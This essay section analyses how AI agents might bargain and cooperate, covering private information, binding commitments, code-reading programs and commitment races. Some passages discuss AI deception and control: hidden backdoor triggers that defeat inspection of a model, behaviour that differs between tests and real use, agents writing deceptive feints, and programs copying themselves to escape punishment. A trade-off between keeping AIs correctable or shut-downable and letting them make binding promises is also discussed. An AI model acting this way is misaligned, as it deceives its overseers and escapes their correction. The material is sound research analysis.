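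### A limit on every bargaining procedure

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, asked whether a better procedure could get round private information when two people consider a sale. They proved that none can do so completely under the following conditions:

- A seller owns one object. Seller and buyer each know what it is worth to them, but neither knows the other's value or can prove their own.
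- The two values are independent, and each could fall anywhere within some range. The ranges overlap, so a sale may or may not make sense.
- Both parties care only about their average result, and a dollar is worth the same to them whatever happens.
- Either party can stay out if, knowing their own value, they expect to lose by taking part.
- No outsider puts in money.

No bargaining procedure then has an equilibrium in which the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does.

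The theorem covers even procedures that nobody has invented yet, thanks to a shortcut that economists call the revelation principle. However the parties haggle, a coordinator could ask each of them for their value in confidence, work out what their haggling would have led to, and announce that result. If a party could gain by lying to the coordinator, it could also have gained by haggling differently. So it is enough to study procedures in which both parties report their values to a coordinator and neither gains by lying.

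Getting a buyer and a seller to report their values honestly is expensive. A buyer understates the object's value in the hope of a lower price. The coordinator could remove that temptation completely by charging the buyer exactly the seller's value, so that the buyer's own report affects only whether the sale happens. For the same reason, the seller should receive the buyer's value. If the object is worth $400 to the seller and $600 to the buyer, the buyer pays $400 and the seller receives $600, so someone else has to provide the remaining $200. This shortfall always equals the whole gain from the sale.

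Suppose that the buyer's and seller's values are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, in thousands of dollars. If the object were sold whenever the buyer valued it more than the seller, the average gain would be 1/6, or about $167, counting cases without a sale as zero. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that an outsider would have to contribute at least that much on average to make all these sales possible. Without a subsidy, the best procedure completes a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4, or $250. Since a gap of size d has probability density 1 − d, the average gain is then the integral of d(1 − d) from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64, or about $141 (84% of the $167).

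A simple procedure achieves this. Both parties write down a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two. In equilibrium, the seller asks for two thirds of their value plus $250, and the buyer offers two thirds of theirs plus about $83. If the seller's value is $400 and the buyer's is $600, the seller asks for $517 and the buyer offers $483, so they lose a deal worth $200. If the buyer's value were $800, the offer would be $617 and they would trade at $567. About 44% of worthwhile sales fail this way, but they are the least valuable ones, so only 16% of the possible gain is lost.

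A commercial intermediary can make things worse. If the two parties could trade only through a profit-maximising broker, the broker would block every sale with a gap below 1/2, and the average gain would fall to 1/12, half of what was possible. A platform without competitors may profit by setting fees that prevent many deals, even though, as the previous section noted, platforms lose commission when deals fail.

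The theorem has exceptions. For example, if the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile sale. Rod Garratt and Marek Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that two parties can also trade efficiently if they are risk-averse enough, or if their wealth has a large enough effect on what they will pay. Their result may help people more than AI agents, because an agent that valued every dollar equally, as Dafoe thinks some AIs might, would fit the theorem's conditions better than most people do.

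*Efficient Bilateral Trade* cites a long line of research in which the loss from private information also shrinks towards zero as the number of buyers and sellers grows. Private information should therefore do less damage in a busy market than in a dispute between two firms or two states, where neither side can deal with someone else instead.

### What greater capability changes

The parties in these models already reason perfectly, so better reasoning alone can't help them. Real parties make mistakes, however, and greater capability should remove some of them. Fearon distinguishes three reasons why two states might disagree about who would win a war: their leaders may be biased, their analysts may reach different conclusions because war is complicated, or each side may know things that the other doesn't. Perfect reasoners would disagree only if they had different information.

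Capability can also change what the parties know. Suppose that A's analysts develop a test that identifies B's type correctly 80% of the time. If the result is "tough", the chance that B is tough rises from 30% to 63%, which is above the threshold of 60%, so A demands only 60. If the result is "weak", the chance falls to about 10% and A demands 90. They now fight only when B is tough and the result is "weak", so the chance of a fight falls from 30% to 6%.

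The same test can also cause fights. If A initially thought there was a 70% chance that B was tough, A would demand 60 without a test and there would be no fighting. With the test, a result of "weak" lowers that chance to 37%, and A demands 90. A now averages 64.4 instead of 60, but fights in 14% of cases. A perfect test would prevent every fight, but an imperfect one can lead A to take a risk it would otherwise have avoided. Clifton warns that small improvements in disclosure and commitment could increase conflict even if perfect disclosure and commitment would end it.

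B can use its own capability to hide weakness. In the earlier case where B is tough with probability 0.3, if a weak B learns to fool the test 25% of the time instead of 20%, a result of "tough" means only a 58% chance that B is tough, which is below the threshold. A then ignores the test and demands 90 every time, and the risk of a fight returns to 30%. General progress in AI improves both inference, which reduces A's uncertainty, and concealment, which increases it again. An agent that is good at inferring a rival's private information from its messages is probably also good at writing messages that reveal nothing.

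*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) suggests that losses from failed bargaining could grow massively with the parties' capabilities. In the demand example, suppose a fight does twice as much damage to A and to either type of B. A tough B would now concede 70 and a weak B the whole 100, so A should risk a fight only if the chance of a tough B is below about 43%, rather than 60%. Greater destructive power makes A more careful, but A still takes the risk when that chance is 30%, and the average combined loss doubles from 6 to 12.

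### When silence gives a party away

Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton point out in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023) that software could be much better than people at making its inner workings readable to others. The theorem assumes that the buyer and seller can each pretend to place any value on the item, so it no longer applies if one of them can prove what it knows.

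A party that can prove its private information may have to do so, because others will draw conclusions from its silence. Take the supply contract described earlier, where the retailer wants the manufacturer to think that demand is weak. Suppose demand is equally likely to be 40, 50, 60, 70 or 80 units, and the retailer can prove what it expects by opening its sales records. If no retailer did so, the manufacturer would assume the average, 60, so a retailer expecting 40 would open its records. The manufacturer would then assume that a silent retailer expected 65 on average, so a retailer expecting 50 would open its records too. The average for silent retailers would rise to 70, a retailer expecting 60 would disclose as well, and so on, until the manufacturer took silence to mean 80. Economists call this unravelling. When it works, each party has a reason to prove what it knows, and private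 information stops causing waste without anyone having to force disclosure.

It can fail for several reasons. The manufacturer may not know whether the retailer has any records to show, in which case silence is less damning. Opening the records may be expensive. Clifton adds that an AI's willingness to fight might depend on so many factors that a rival could discover it only by running simulations that take a lot of computing power, and even then might not be sure it had the real information.

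A party may also gain nothing by disclosing its private information. In the demand example, a tough B that proves its toughness will face a demand of 60 and keep 40, which is what it expects from a fight. If B has to give up anything to prove its toughness, it will prefer to stay silent. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) examines situations like this, where a party that reveals everything gets no more than it could by walking away. In some equilibria, the party does worse than if it had no evidence to show. For instance, when B is tough with probability 0.7 and cannot offer evidence either way, A is cautious and even a weak B keeps 40. If tough Bs can prove their toughness and do so, A can infer that a silent B is weak, and the weak B keeps only 10.

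DiGiovanni and Clifton's main example concerns information that is dangerous to reveal. Suppose that B has a weak point in one of two places, and that inspectors measuring its strength would also see which. To add invented numbers to the demand example, suppose that A gains 5 and B loses 20 if A makes a surprise attack on the right place, but A loses 8 if it attacks the wrong one. A won't attack on a guess, because it would lose 1.5 on average. But after an inspection A would attack, and a tough B would end up with 20 instead of 40. So even a tough B refuses inspection, A can't treat the refusal as a sign of weakness, and the 30% risk of a fight remains. If B could prove its toughness without showing the weak point, this obstacle would disappear. That may be hard for an AI if the proof is its own source code, or a neural network that doesn't keep its secrets in a separate part.

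### Disclosure on conditions

When B is tough, it would reveal its private information if A first committed not to misuse it. DiGiovanni and Clifton build their solution on this idea. Each party submits a program that reveals its information and carries out an agreed plan only if the other party's program will do the same. Otherwise, it reveals nothing and punishes the other party.

In the demand example, A could commit to take 55 from a B that proves it is tough and 88 from a B that proves it is weak, and never to attack the weak point. Because there would be no fight, a tough B would keep 45 instead of 40, a weak B would keep 12 instead of 10, and A would average 0.3 × 55 + 0.7 × 88 = 78.1 instead of 75. A weak B would prefer the tough B's 45, but it has to prove its true type to get any deal.

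DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that with such programs, any feasible result, including one that wastes nothing, can be an equilibrium as long as each party expects at least what it could secure if the others tried to punish it. Like ordinary disclosure, their method removes the theorem's condition that nobody can prove their value. The binding promises make disclosure safe, but they wouldn't be enough without proof, because a weak B could still pretend to be tough.

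Each program needs to determine what the other will do before it decides, which could create an endless loop. DiGiovanni and Clifton avoid this by having each program cooperate unconditionally with some small probability, which leaves it slightly open to exploitation. If that probability is 1%, a cheat could gain at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game.

Conditional disclosure also works when nothing dangerous is at stake. The workshop version of the paper, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), describes a contest in which two firms both pay their bids but only the higher bidder wins, as when two companies spend money lobbying for one licence. Each firm's value for the prize is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Both firms could prove their values, but there is an equilibrium in which neither does. On average, they then spend a total of 1/3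 on a prize worth 2/3 to the winner. With conditional disclosure, they could compare values and let the firm that values the prize more win it with a token bid. This would raise the expected profit of a firm with a value of 0.8 from 0.32 to almost 0.64.

These results show that good equilibria exist, but the parties still have to settle on one. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) reports a similar gap for a simpler tool, binding promises to pay. If the uninformed party makes its promises first, an efficient equilibrium always exists, but other equilibria can be worse. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither today's AI systems nor human institutions are transparent enough for their method, and that systems from different developers might not be able to verify each other's promises. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) similarly notes that making agents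 reveal their strategies or source code may be impractical.

### Delegates in a sealed box

Speaking to 80,000 Hours, Allan Dafoe suggested a more limited kind of disclosure. Each side puts an AI delegate into a sealed box, where the two delegates bargain. They report only a proposed deal or that there isn't one. Bargainers often hold back facts or stall because the other side could use what it learns against them, and the box removes that reason. A delegate could admit a weakness without exposing its principal to attack.

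But delegates in a sealed box can still lie. A seller who values an object at $400 can have its delegate claim a value of $517. The coordinator in Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem already hears both parties in confidence and announces only the result, so the theorem still applies when the delegates can lie. In the example with values between 0 and 1, the box could recover at most 84% of the gain.

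The box can work better if the delegates can check each other's claims inside it. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's version, each agent puts in a copy of itself, and the copies read each other's full code. If a copy tries to send out information the other side has refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents. The parties can then prove their values without exposing anything else. This relaxes the same condition that conditional disclosure relaxes.

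Reading an AI's code may not show whether its claims are true. Dafoe noted that a developer could hide a backdoor in an AI, perhaps a single neuron that reverses its goals, and that this would change the meaning of everything else an inspector read. A dishonest principal could also mislead an honest delegate. If the seller falsely told its delegate that the object was worth $517, the delegate's code would contain that figure and the inspection would find nothing wrong. Inspection works best for facts about the AI itself, or for facts that outside records can confirm.

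Clifton's 2020 research agenda imagines two countries that avoid war by dividing a territory according to a randomly drawn result from a war simulator they both trust. Such a simulator could in principle have helped Japan and Russia in 1904 if it had kept each side's plans secret and revealed only the odds of victory. But Japan could have overstated the quality of its troops, so Russia would have wanted to inspect them.

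## Promises that cannot be enforced, and what AI could do about them

Even if the war simulator had worked, and Japan and Russia had both known the true odds in 1904, they might still have fought, because a settlement also has to last. One side may expect the other to break it later, and the other may have no convincing way to promise that it won't. This is a commitment problem, in which a party can't bind itself to a promise it will later want to break.

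Suppose A and B dispute a territory worth 100, and neither has private information. Each side loses 10 if they fight, whoever wins. A has a 0.5 chance of winning today, but B is growing stronger, and A's chance will fall to 0.2 by tomorrow. If they fight today, each side expects 50 − 10 = 40, so both would prefer an even split.

But B can reopen the split tomorrow, when it will expect 80 − 10 = 70 from a fight and so will concede at most 30. A foresees this and attacks today, because it gets 40 by fighting now and no more than 30 by waiting. B would gladly promise A half, since keeping 50 is better than the 40 it would get from fighting today, but A knows that B will want to break the promise tomorrow.

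Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows that several kinds of war fit this pattern. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power is larger than the amount a fight would waste. Here the shift moves 30 from A to B, and a fight wastes 20. If A's chance of winning fell only to 0.35, B would concede up to 45 tomorrow, and A might reasonably wait.

Clifton mentions two remedies. B could commit itself not to grow stronger, or it could compensate A. Compensation works without any promise if B can pay today. If B hands over 30 in cash, each side ends up with between 40 and 60, whatever they agree about the territory tomorrow. But B needs to have the cash, and A needs to be able to keep it from B once B is stronger.

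States that can't trust each other's promises can end up at war even when the balance of power isn't shifting. In another of Powell's models, the cost of deterrence is enough to cause a war. Suppose two states each have an income of 50 a year, and each must spend 15 of it on arms to deter the other, which leaves 35. A war that either is equally likely to win would permanently destroy a fifth of their joint income, but the winner would get the remaining 80 a year and no longer need an army. Leaving aside the year of the war, each state expects an average of 40 a year from fighting, which is better than 35. Both would rather disarm and keep 50, but neither can trust the other to stay disarmed.

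Powell also uses the length of wars as evidence that hidden information can't fully explain war. After a few years of fighting, both sides usually know each other's strength quite well. Yet of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years.

### A die instead of a war

Wei Dai gives an example in which two countries agree on the odds of a war. Country A would conquer country B with probability 0.9, and the war would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could instead roll a ten-sided die, with A taking over B on nine of the faces. The odds would be the same, and each side would save $1 trillion.

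But if the tenth face comes up, A still has the stronger army and nothing binds it to the result, so it attacks anyway. This raises B's overall chance of losing its independence to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. If B values its independence at more than $10 trillion, a one-in-ten chance of keeping it is worth more than the cost of a war, so B would also fight after losing the roll. B could instead surrender and be compensated for giving up that chance, but A could confiscate the compensation once it ruled B.

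Wei Dai thinks enforcing deals is usually a bigger obstacle to cooperation than negotiating them. In a large company, for instance, most people would be better off if everyone stopped shirking and political infighting, but nobody can enforce such a deal.

### Is every failure a commitment problem?

The die is also relevant to prizes that the parties can't divide, which some scholars treat as a separate cause of war. Powell argues that they aren't, because fighting over such a prize amounts to a lottery that harms both sides, and both would always prefer one with the same odds and no fighting. He compares this to two firms in a contract dispute, which do better with an arbitrator than in court if their chances are about the same, but only if the loser can't then sue anyway. Parties at war lack a way to bind the loser, which is a commitment problem. Powell therefore reduces the causes of war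 to two, private information and commitment problems.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe credited Powell with the broader claim that basically every failure of cooperation is a commitment problem, because the parties could always have committed to a judge who would settle the matter. Powell's article doesn't go that far, since it treats private information as a separate cause. But the earlier example, where only B knew whether it was tough, gives the broader claim some support. A averaged 75 by demanding 90 and risking a fight. Before learning its own type, B could expect 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 10 = 19. If both sides had bound themselves at that point to a fixed split of 78 for A and 22 for B, both would have gained, and they would never have fought. A B that turned out to be tough would regret the deal, because it could get 40 by fighting, so the deal needs enforcement.

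In practice B usually knows how strong it is before the talks begin, so a tough B won't sign. Binding promises come too late to replace disclosure, so it makes sense to treat Powell's two causes separately.

### What binding promises would achieve

If nothing is hidden, binding promises could fix almost any failure to cooperate. In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) study two players who each choose a device, such as a lawyer with fixed instructions, to act for them. Each device can respond to the device the other player chose. Either player can also decline to use a device and play the game in the ordinary way. Kalai and colleagues prove that some choice of devices makes an outcome an equilibrium if the players could bring it about, by a joint lottery if necessary, and it gives each player at least what that player could secure if the other tried to keep its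 payoff low. Economists already knew a similar result for endlessly repeated games, but this one needs no repetition.

Their simplest example is a divorce, but it also fits the two firms swapping data. A tough lawyer always defects, while a flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and defects against anyone else. If both firms hire flexible lawyers, each gets 1 and neither has a reason to switch. A firm that switched to a tough lawyer, or sent junk data without using a lawyer, would get 0 because the other firm's lawyer would defect too.

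The lawyers respond to each other's type and never to each other's actions. This avoids promises that contradict each other, as when two shops each advertise that they will charge $50 less than the other and no pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. It also avoids promises that leave the outcome open. If each side promises to do whatever the other does, they can keep their promises either by both cooperating or by both defecting.

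The countries can run the joint lottery without a trusted referee. In Wei Dai's example, each country could seal a digit from 0 to 9 in an envelope. They then open the envelopes and add the digits, and B stays independent if the sum ends in 0. As long as one country picks at random, the other can't influence the odds. Cryptography can replace the envelopes, and binding commitments would make both countries accept the result. In the power-shift example, B would bind itself to leave A half the territory tomorrow if A doesn't attack today. Each side would get 50, and neither could secure more than 40 by fighting today.

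The theorem shows what suitable devices would make possible, but Kalai and colleagues call their devices mathematical constructs and leave open whether realistic ones exist. They also note that so many outcomes become equilibria that the parties need a good deal of coordination to settle on one, and parties that commit separately may make incompatible demands.

### Programs that read each other's code

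Most binding promises between people are binding because courts enforce them, but no court can reliably enforce promises between states. AIs might be able to make their promises binding without an outside enforcer. This possibility is the strongest argument for the super-cooperative AGI hypothesis, because it offers a way around the lack of enforcement, which better reasoning alone can't fix.

The simplest version replaces the lawyers with computer programs. Each firm submits a program, which reads the other firm's program and then cooperates or defects. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. If both firms submit it, they both cooperate, and neither gains by submitting anything else. But this arrangement is fragile, because both programs defect if one firm's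 programmer renames a single variable.

A more robust program simulates its opponent and copies what it does. Like the conditional-disclosure programs described earlier, it avoids an endless loop by sometimes cooperating without simulating, here 1% of the time, so two of these programs always cooperate with each other. A program that always defects against it gets 1.5 one time in a hundred, an average of 0.015, but would get 1 by cooperating.

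Another approach uses proof. A program called DupocBot defects unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, so nobody can exploit it. Two DupocBots cooperate with each other, even though each does so only if it can prove that the other will. This follows from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb: if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement. Here the statement is that both programs cooperate. If a proof of it existed, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The system can verify this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that they cooperate. Andrew Critch and colleagues showed that the argument still works when the programs can search only for proofs up to some length, if the limit is high enough.

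In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) formalize this theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They also study programs that learn only part of the truth about each other, for instance by questioning the other program or knowing which family of models it comes from. If the programs learn nothing, the game reduces to the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. In experiments on the Prisoner's Dilemma, greater transparency allowed more cooperation in equilibrium and also led to more cooperation when successful programs spread by copying. Partial transparency may therefore be useful well before anyone can read an AI completely.

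Language models can already read and write such programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% when the researchers had scrambled the names in the code. Models made more mistakes on programs that, like the simulating program above, involve chance.

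An error rate of 12% needn't ruin cooperation. Suppose each firm in the data swap uses a reader that misjudges the other's program 12% of the time, and cooperates whenever the reader says the other will. Two honest firms then average 0.88 each, while a firm that always defects averages 0.18 against an honest one. The defecting firm does better than an honest one only if it can fool the other firm's reader more than about 59% of the time. However, none of the 239 strategies was written to fool a reader, so the error rate could be higher against a program that was.

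In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents running on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other and revise them over ten rounds after reading the opponent's previous version. Some agents had instructions to deceive where it would help. Those agents wrote feints into their code but didn't score much higher than their opponents. This is encouraging, although it comes from one model and two simple games. Conitzer and Oesterheld also point out that standard learning algorithms tend to end up at mutual defection even when the programs can read each other.

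In these games the language model itself is opaque, but it makes its commitment through a short program that the other side can read. For the commitment to be binding, somebody has to guarantee that this program alone makes the move. A bank or an exchange could do that for payments, so AI agents may soon be able to make binding promises about money, but it is much harder to see who could do it for an army.

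### Inspecting a copy

If a short program can't stand in for the agent, the other side has to examine the agent itself. Sceptics compare this to people trying to cooperate by studying each other's brain scans. A neural network's code consists mostly of numbers that nobody wrote by hand, and the other side can read them without understanding them.

But software can be copied, and the other side can test a copy without understanding how it works. Rob Wiblin suggested to Dafoe that a developer could show that its model always accepts a certain kind of bargain, and that every exact copy would do the same. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that an agent may behave well because it can't tell a test from the real thing. In one of their examples, player 1 can give player 2 $10, which triples to $30, and player 2 can then send some back. Ordinarily player 2 would keep everything, so player 1 gives nothing.

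Now suppose player 1 sometimes runs a copy of player 2 first, and pays only if the copy returns $15. At other times it pays without checking. If player 2 can't tell the difference, it has to behave the same way in both cases. It always keeps $15 if it returns $15, whereas if it keeps everything, it gets $30 but only when player 1 didn't check. So player 2 does better by returning the money if player 1 checks more than half the time.

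A hidden trigger, like the backdoor described earlier, would defeat this test. The copy would pass every time, and player 2's developer could use a secret phrase to change the model's behaviour when real money arrives. States could have an innocent reason to plant such triggers. Wiblin suggested that a government might do so to make its military models useless to a thief. Dafoe replied that this would give thieves a reason to invest in detecting triggers. It's hard to say whether hiding triggers or detecting them would improve faster.

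Negotiators often have little reason to let the other side inspect them, especially if they have a weakness to hide. A party making a promise has more reason to allow inspection, because it wants to be believed. In the power-shift example, B gets 50 if A believes its promise and 40 if A doesn't, so B should accept any inspection from which it would lose less than 10. Inspection could still expose secrets worth more than 10. DiGiovanni and Clifton's conditional programs would help by revealing B's workings only to an A that had bound itself not to exploit them.

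Parties can sometimes check whether a promise is being kept by monitoring behaviour, without knowing each other's intentions. Tim Fist, a technology-policy researcher, gave the Center for Humane Technology the example of the seismic monitoring behind the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Instruments that detect underground explosions help countries check whether others are keeping a promise not to test nuclear weapons. This works for promises about large physical events, but what an AI does on a private server produces no comparable signal.

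### Merging goals

Wei Dai suggested a more radical solution, in which two AIs merge into one. If each AI has an explicit utility function (a formula that gives every outcome a score, which the AI tries to maximise), the merged agent could maximise a weighted sum of the two functions. No promise between the AIs would then need enforcing, because they would be a single agent.

Critics replied that AIs may not have explicit utility functions. A neural network's goals may be spread throughout it, with no separate part to extract and combine. Wei Dai answered that the AIs wouldn't need a formula. They could find the parts of their networks that represent their goals and train a new system on a weighted average of the outputs. Dai also argued that AIs that couldn't separate out their goals would be outcompeted by nearly as intelligent AIs that could. This assumes that such AIs are possible and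 that somebody builds them.

Even with explicit goals, the AIs would still have to bargain over the terms. Suppose AIs A and B together control 100 units of resources. Each unit spent on A's goal adds 1 point to A's score, and each unit spent on B's goal adds 2 points to B's score. A merged agent that maximises the sum of the two scores will spend everything on B's goal. If A's score counts double, the merged agent is indifferent between all divisions. No choice of weights makes it prefer an even split, so the two AIs have to agree on the split itself and build it into the merged agent.

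Agents that merge face a further problem if they disagree about the facts. Andrew Critch has argued that they will in effect bet their shares of influence on their predictions, so the merged agent increasingly favours whichever of them predicted better. Both may accept this beforehand because each expects to win.

### Building a successor together

Two AIs that can't merge might instead build a third to carry out their treaty, an idea Dafoe credits to Carl Shulman. This makes inspection easier, because both sides can watch the new system being built from the start and neither has to reveal its own workings. In his own interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman said that AIs could be more transparent than humans, so that people could demonstrate to one another how a system works. He also called for intense joint auditing of any AI that could impose its will by force, with a large majority approving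 its motives beforehand.

The successor can enforce the treaty only if it has more power than either side could use to overturn it, so both sides have to hand power over. Whoever goes first becomes weaker for a while, which recreates the power-shift problem. Handing power over in small steps can help. Suppose A and B dispute something worth 100, and the successor will eventually give each side 50. If they fought, each would have an equal chance of winning and would lose 10 from the fighting. If A hands over part of its army first, B still expects less than 50 from attacking as long as its chance of winning stays below 60%. So A can safely hand over a little, then B, and so on. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe research on this kind of alternating disarmament, in which each step must be verified before the next. Some disputes have no safe sequence of steps, and in general it is computationally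 hard to find out whether one exists.

AIs may also lack the time to build more transparent successors. Clifton points out that if these are slow and difficult to design, an AI that stops to build one may fall dangerously behind its rivals. Early systems might be able to start a destructive conflict before they could design a successor at all. Both problems arise during the transition to more advanced AI, so much more advanced AIs might still be able to build such a successor reliably.

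### Who can undo the promise

An AI's promise binds its principal only if the principal can't retrain the AI or switch it off. Shulman similarly pointed out that having AI soldiers that refuse illegal orders is no use if somebody can illegally reprogram them to obey. An AI that enforced a treaty would also have to be protected from being retrained or switched off by either of the two governments that signed it. Yet many safety researchers want people to be able to correct or shut down any AI. Wei Dai noted that an AI built that way apparently couldn't merge with one that wasn't. Principals may therefore have to choose between keeping full control of an AI and letting it make promises that others can rely on.

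Societies punish cheats partly by remembering them, and people can't easily change their bodies or names. A program that has broken a promise may also be able to escape punishment by copying itself elsewhere and starting again under a new identity. If there is always a 90% chance of another round in the repeated data swap, a firm that always cooperates can expect a total of 10. A cheat gets 1.5 in the first round, then 1.5 each time a partner takes it for a newcomer and nothing when a partner recognises it. Cheating is the better strategy if the cheat can pass as a newcomer more than about 63% of the time.

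The parties can deal with this by holding someone responsible for the program. The firm that deploys it can be found and made to pay, even if the program can't. Or each side can leave a deposit that it loses if it defects. In the data swap, defecting is worth 0.5 more than cooperating, whatever the other firm does, so any deposit above 0.5 makes cooperating the better choice. Two firms in the same country can easily find a bank to hold the money, but two rival states would first have to agree on a holder that neither could bribe or coerce.

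## Incompatible demands, where stronger commitment can make things worse

Suppose two rival states do find someone to hold their deposits, and can make any promise binding. They still have to decide what to promise. Usually many deals are better for both sides than fighting, but each side prefers a different one, and each can bind itself to insist on the one it likes best. If both do so, they may end up with incompatible commitments, meaning binding demands that no deal can satisfy.

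### A game with two demands

Let two parties divide a pie of 100. Each makes one binding demand, for either 40 or 60, before seeing the other's. If the demands fit, each party gets what it asked for (if both ask for 40, the last 20 goes to waste). If both ask for 60, neither gets anything. The table gives A's payoff first:

| | B demands 40 | B demands 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **A demands 40** | 40, 40 | 40, 60 |
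| **A demands 60** | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |

This game has two one-sided equilibria. If B expects A to demand 60, B's best reply is to demand 40, and the same holds with the roles swapped. Neither equilibrium wastes anything, but each player prefers the one in which it gets 60.

There is also a symmetric equilibrium, in which each party randomly demands 60 one time in three and 40 otherwise. A party that demands 40 always gets it. A party that demands 60 gets it two times in three and otherwise gets nothing, which also averages 40, so neither can gain by changing its strategy. Both demand 60 in one meeting out of nine. On average, the two parties together lose 20 of the 100, even though neither makes an error, hides anything or breaks its word.

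Parties that aren't in equilibrium can do worse. Demanding 60 is the better choice for anyone who thinks the other party is less than one-third likely to do the same. If each party puts that chance at a quarter, each expects 45 on average from demanding 60, so both demand it and clash. Clifton calls this miscoordination, and argues that better disclosure and more credible promises don't remove it, because parties sometimes have to commit before they know what others have committed to.

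### Why they might not split it evenly

The obvious solution is to take 50 each. Two people would probably do that, and so would two AIs that had learned from the same human writing. But an even split is obvious only because the two parties are in identical positions, and firms or states rarely are.

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which reasonable standards of fairness favour different outcomes. Two players each choose between two options, and both get nothing unless they choose the same one. The first option gives them 4 and 1, and the second gives them 2 each. Someone who wants the largest total will choose the first, and someone who cares most about the worse-off player will choose the second. A third standard, proposed by John Nash, maximises the product of the two players' gains. It is best met by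 tossing a coin between the options, because the players then average 3 and 1.5, which gives a product of 4.5, compared with 4 for either option alone.

Stastny and colleagues trained pairs of simple agents with learning methods designed to produce cooperation, then matched agents that had trained separately. In games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, which have only one cooperative outcome, the new partners usually cooperated. In lopsided bargaining games, new partners that followed the same standard of fairness did slightly worse than agents that had trained together, and those that followed different standards did much worse. In one game, some agents mistook a partner's different idea of fairness for cheating and punished the partner for it.

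The researchers then built agents that could switch to another standard when they noticed their partner following it. These agents failed to coordinate with a partner only when the two shared no standard. But the flexible agents were easy to exploit, because an agent that accepts either of two standards follows whichever one a rigid partner insists on. In the demand game, such an agent would always settle for 40. A developer therefore has some reason to make its own AI rigid and hope that the others are flexible.

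More capable AIs could discuss fairness at length, and Stastny and colleagues suggest training agents to deliberate together about which principle of fairness to use. This might settle honest disagreements, but a faithful delegate will know which principle favours the party it represents, and it has a reason to argue for that one.

### The race to commit first

If A binds itself to demanding 60 and B finds out in time, B will settle for 40. Committing first is therefore worth 20 more than committing second. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argues that this advantage could push AI systems to commit too early.

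The argument is about agents that choose actions only for their expected consequences. Such an agent will threaten anyone likely to give in without retaliating, and will itself give in to credible threats unless it has a reputation to protect. When two of these agents meet, the one that commits first can largely control what the other does. Who counts as first depends more on what each agent knows than on when it commits. An agent that has worked out what its rival is committed to must adapt to that commitment, so it can lose by studying its rival before making its own commitment. The agents would be better off if both thought longer, but each has a reason to commit while it still knows very little.

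In Kokotajlo's example, two AGIs each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. The other sets the limit at the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. Years later they meet, and their commitments force them into all-out war.

A dispute over water shows how these standards can conflict. Suppose a river supplies 100 units, and country A can use all of them but country B can use only 50. Nash gives each country 50, because that split maximizes the product of their gains. Kalai-Smorodinsky gives A twice as much as B, about 67 to 33, because A can use twice as much. If A's AI follows Kalai-Smorodinsky and B's follows Nash, their claims add up to 117, and each AI treats the other's claim as bullying that it should resist.

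The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Anthony DiGiovanni, 2026) describes a simpler case. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand before either discovers that the other has done the same.

Each AI could try to avoid this with a conditional commitment, demanding 60% unless it finds that the other has made an incompatible demand. But if the other AI knows about this exception, it can demand 60% and wait for the first to back down. Each AI may therefore decide that it is safer to leave the exception out. Clifton instead suggests a series of fallbacks, in which parties whose commitments clash move on to a second round of bargaining designed for that case, then a third if necessary. This helps, though the parties could make incompatible demands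 about the later rounds too.

Better tools for commitment can make this worse. Suppose that A and B would split a pie worth 100 evenly if neither committed, but each can first try to commit to taking everything. Each attempt works with probability q. If only one works, that party gets 100, and if both work, neither gets anything. Each party has reason to try, because it gets nothing either way if its rival succeeds, and has a chance of getting 100 instead of 50 if its rival fails. So both try, and both commitments work with probability q², leaving them with nothing. If attempts work half the time, this happens in 25% of cases and each party averages 37.5. If attempts work 90% of the time, it happens in 81% of cases and each party averages only 9.5.

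This example is so bleak because the parties demand everything. If they could commit to demanding at most 60, a party that held back would get at least 40, so it would do better to hold back whenever its rival's attempt to commit had more than a one-in-five chance of working. Similarly, in the original demand game, demanding 60 stops being worthwhile once the other party has more than a one-in-three chance of demanding 60 too. Agents that understand the race therefore have a reason to moderate their demands, but they would still clash sometimes. In the symmetric equilibrium, they clash in one meeting out of nine.

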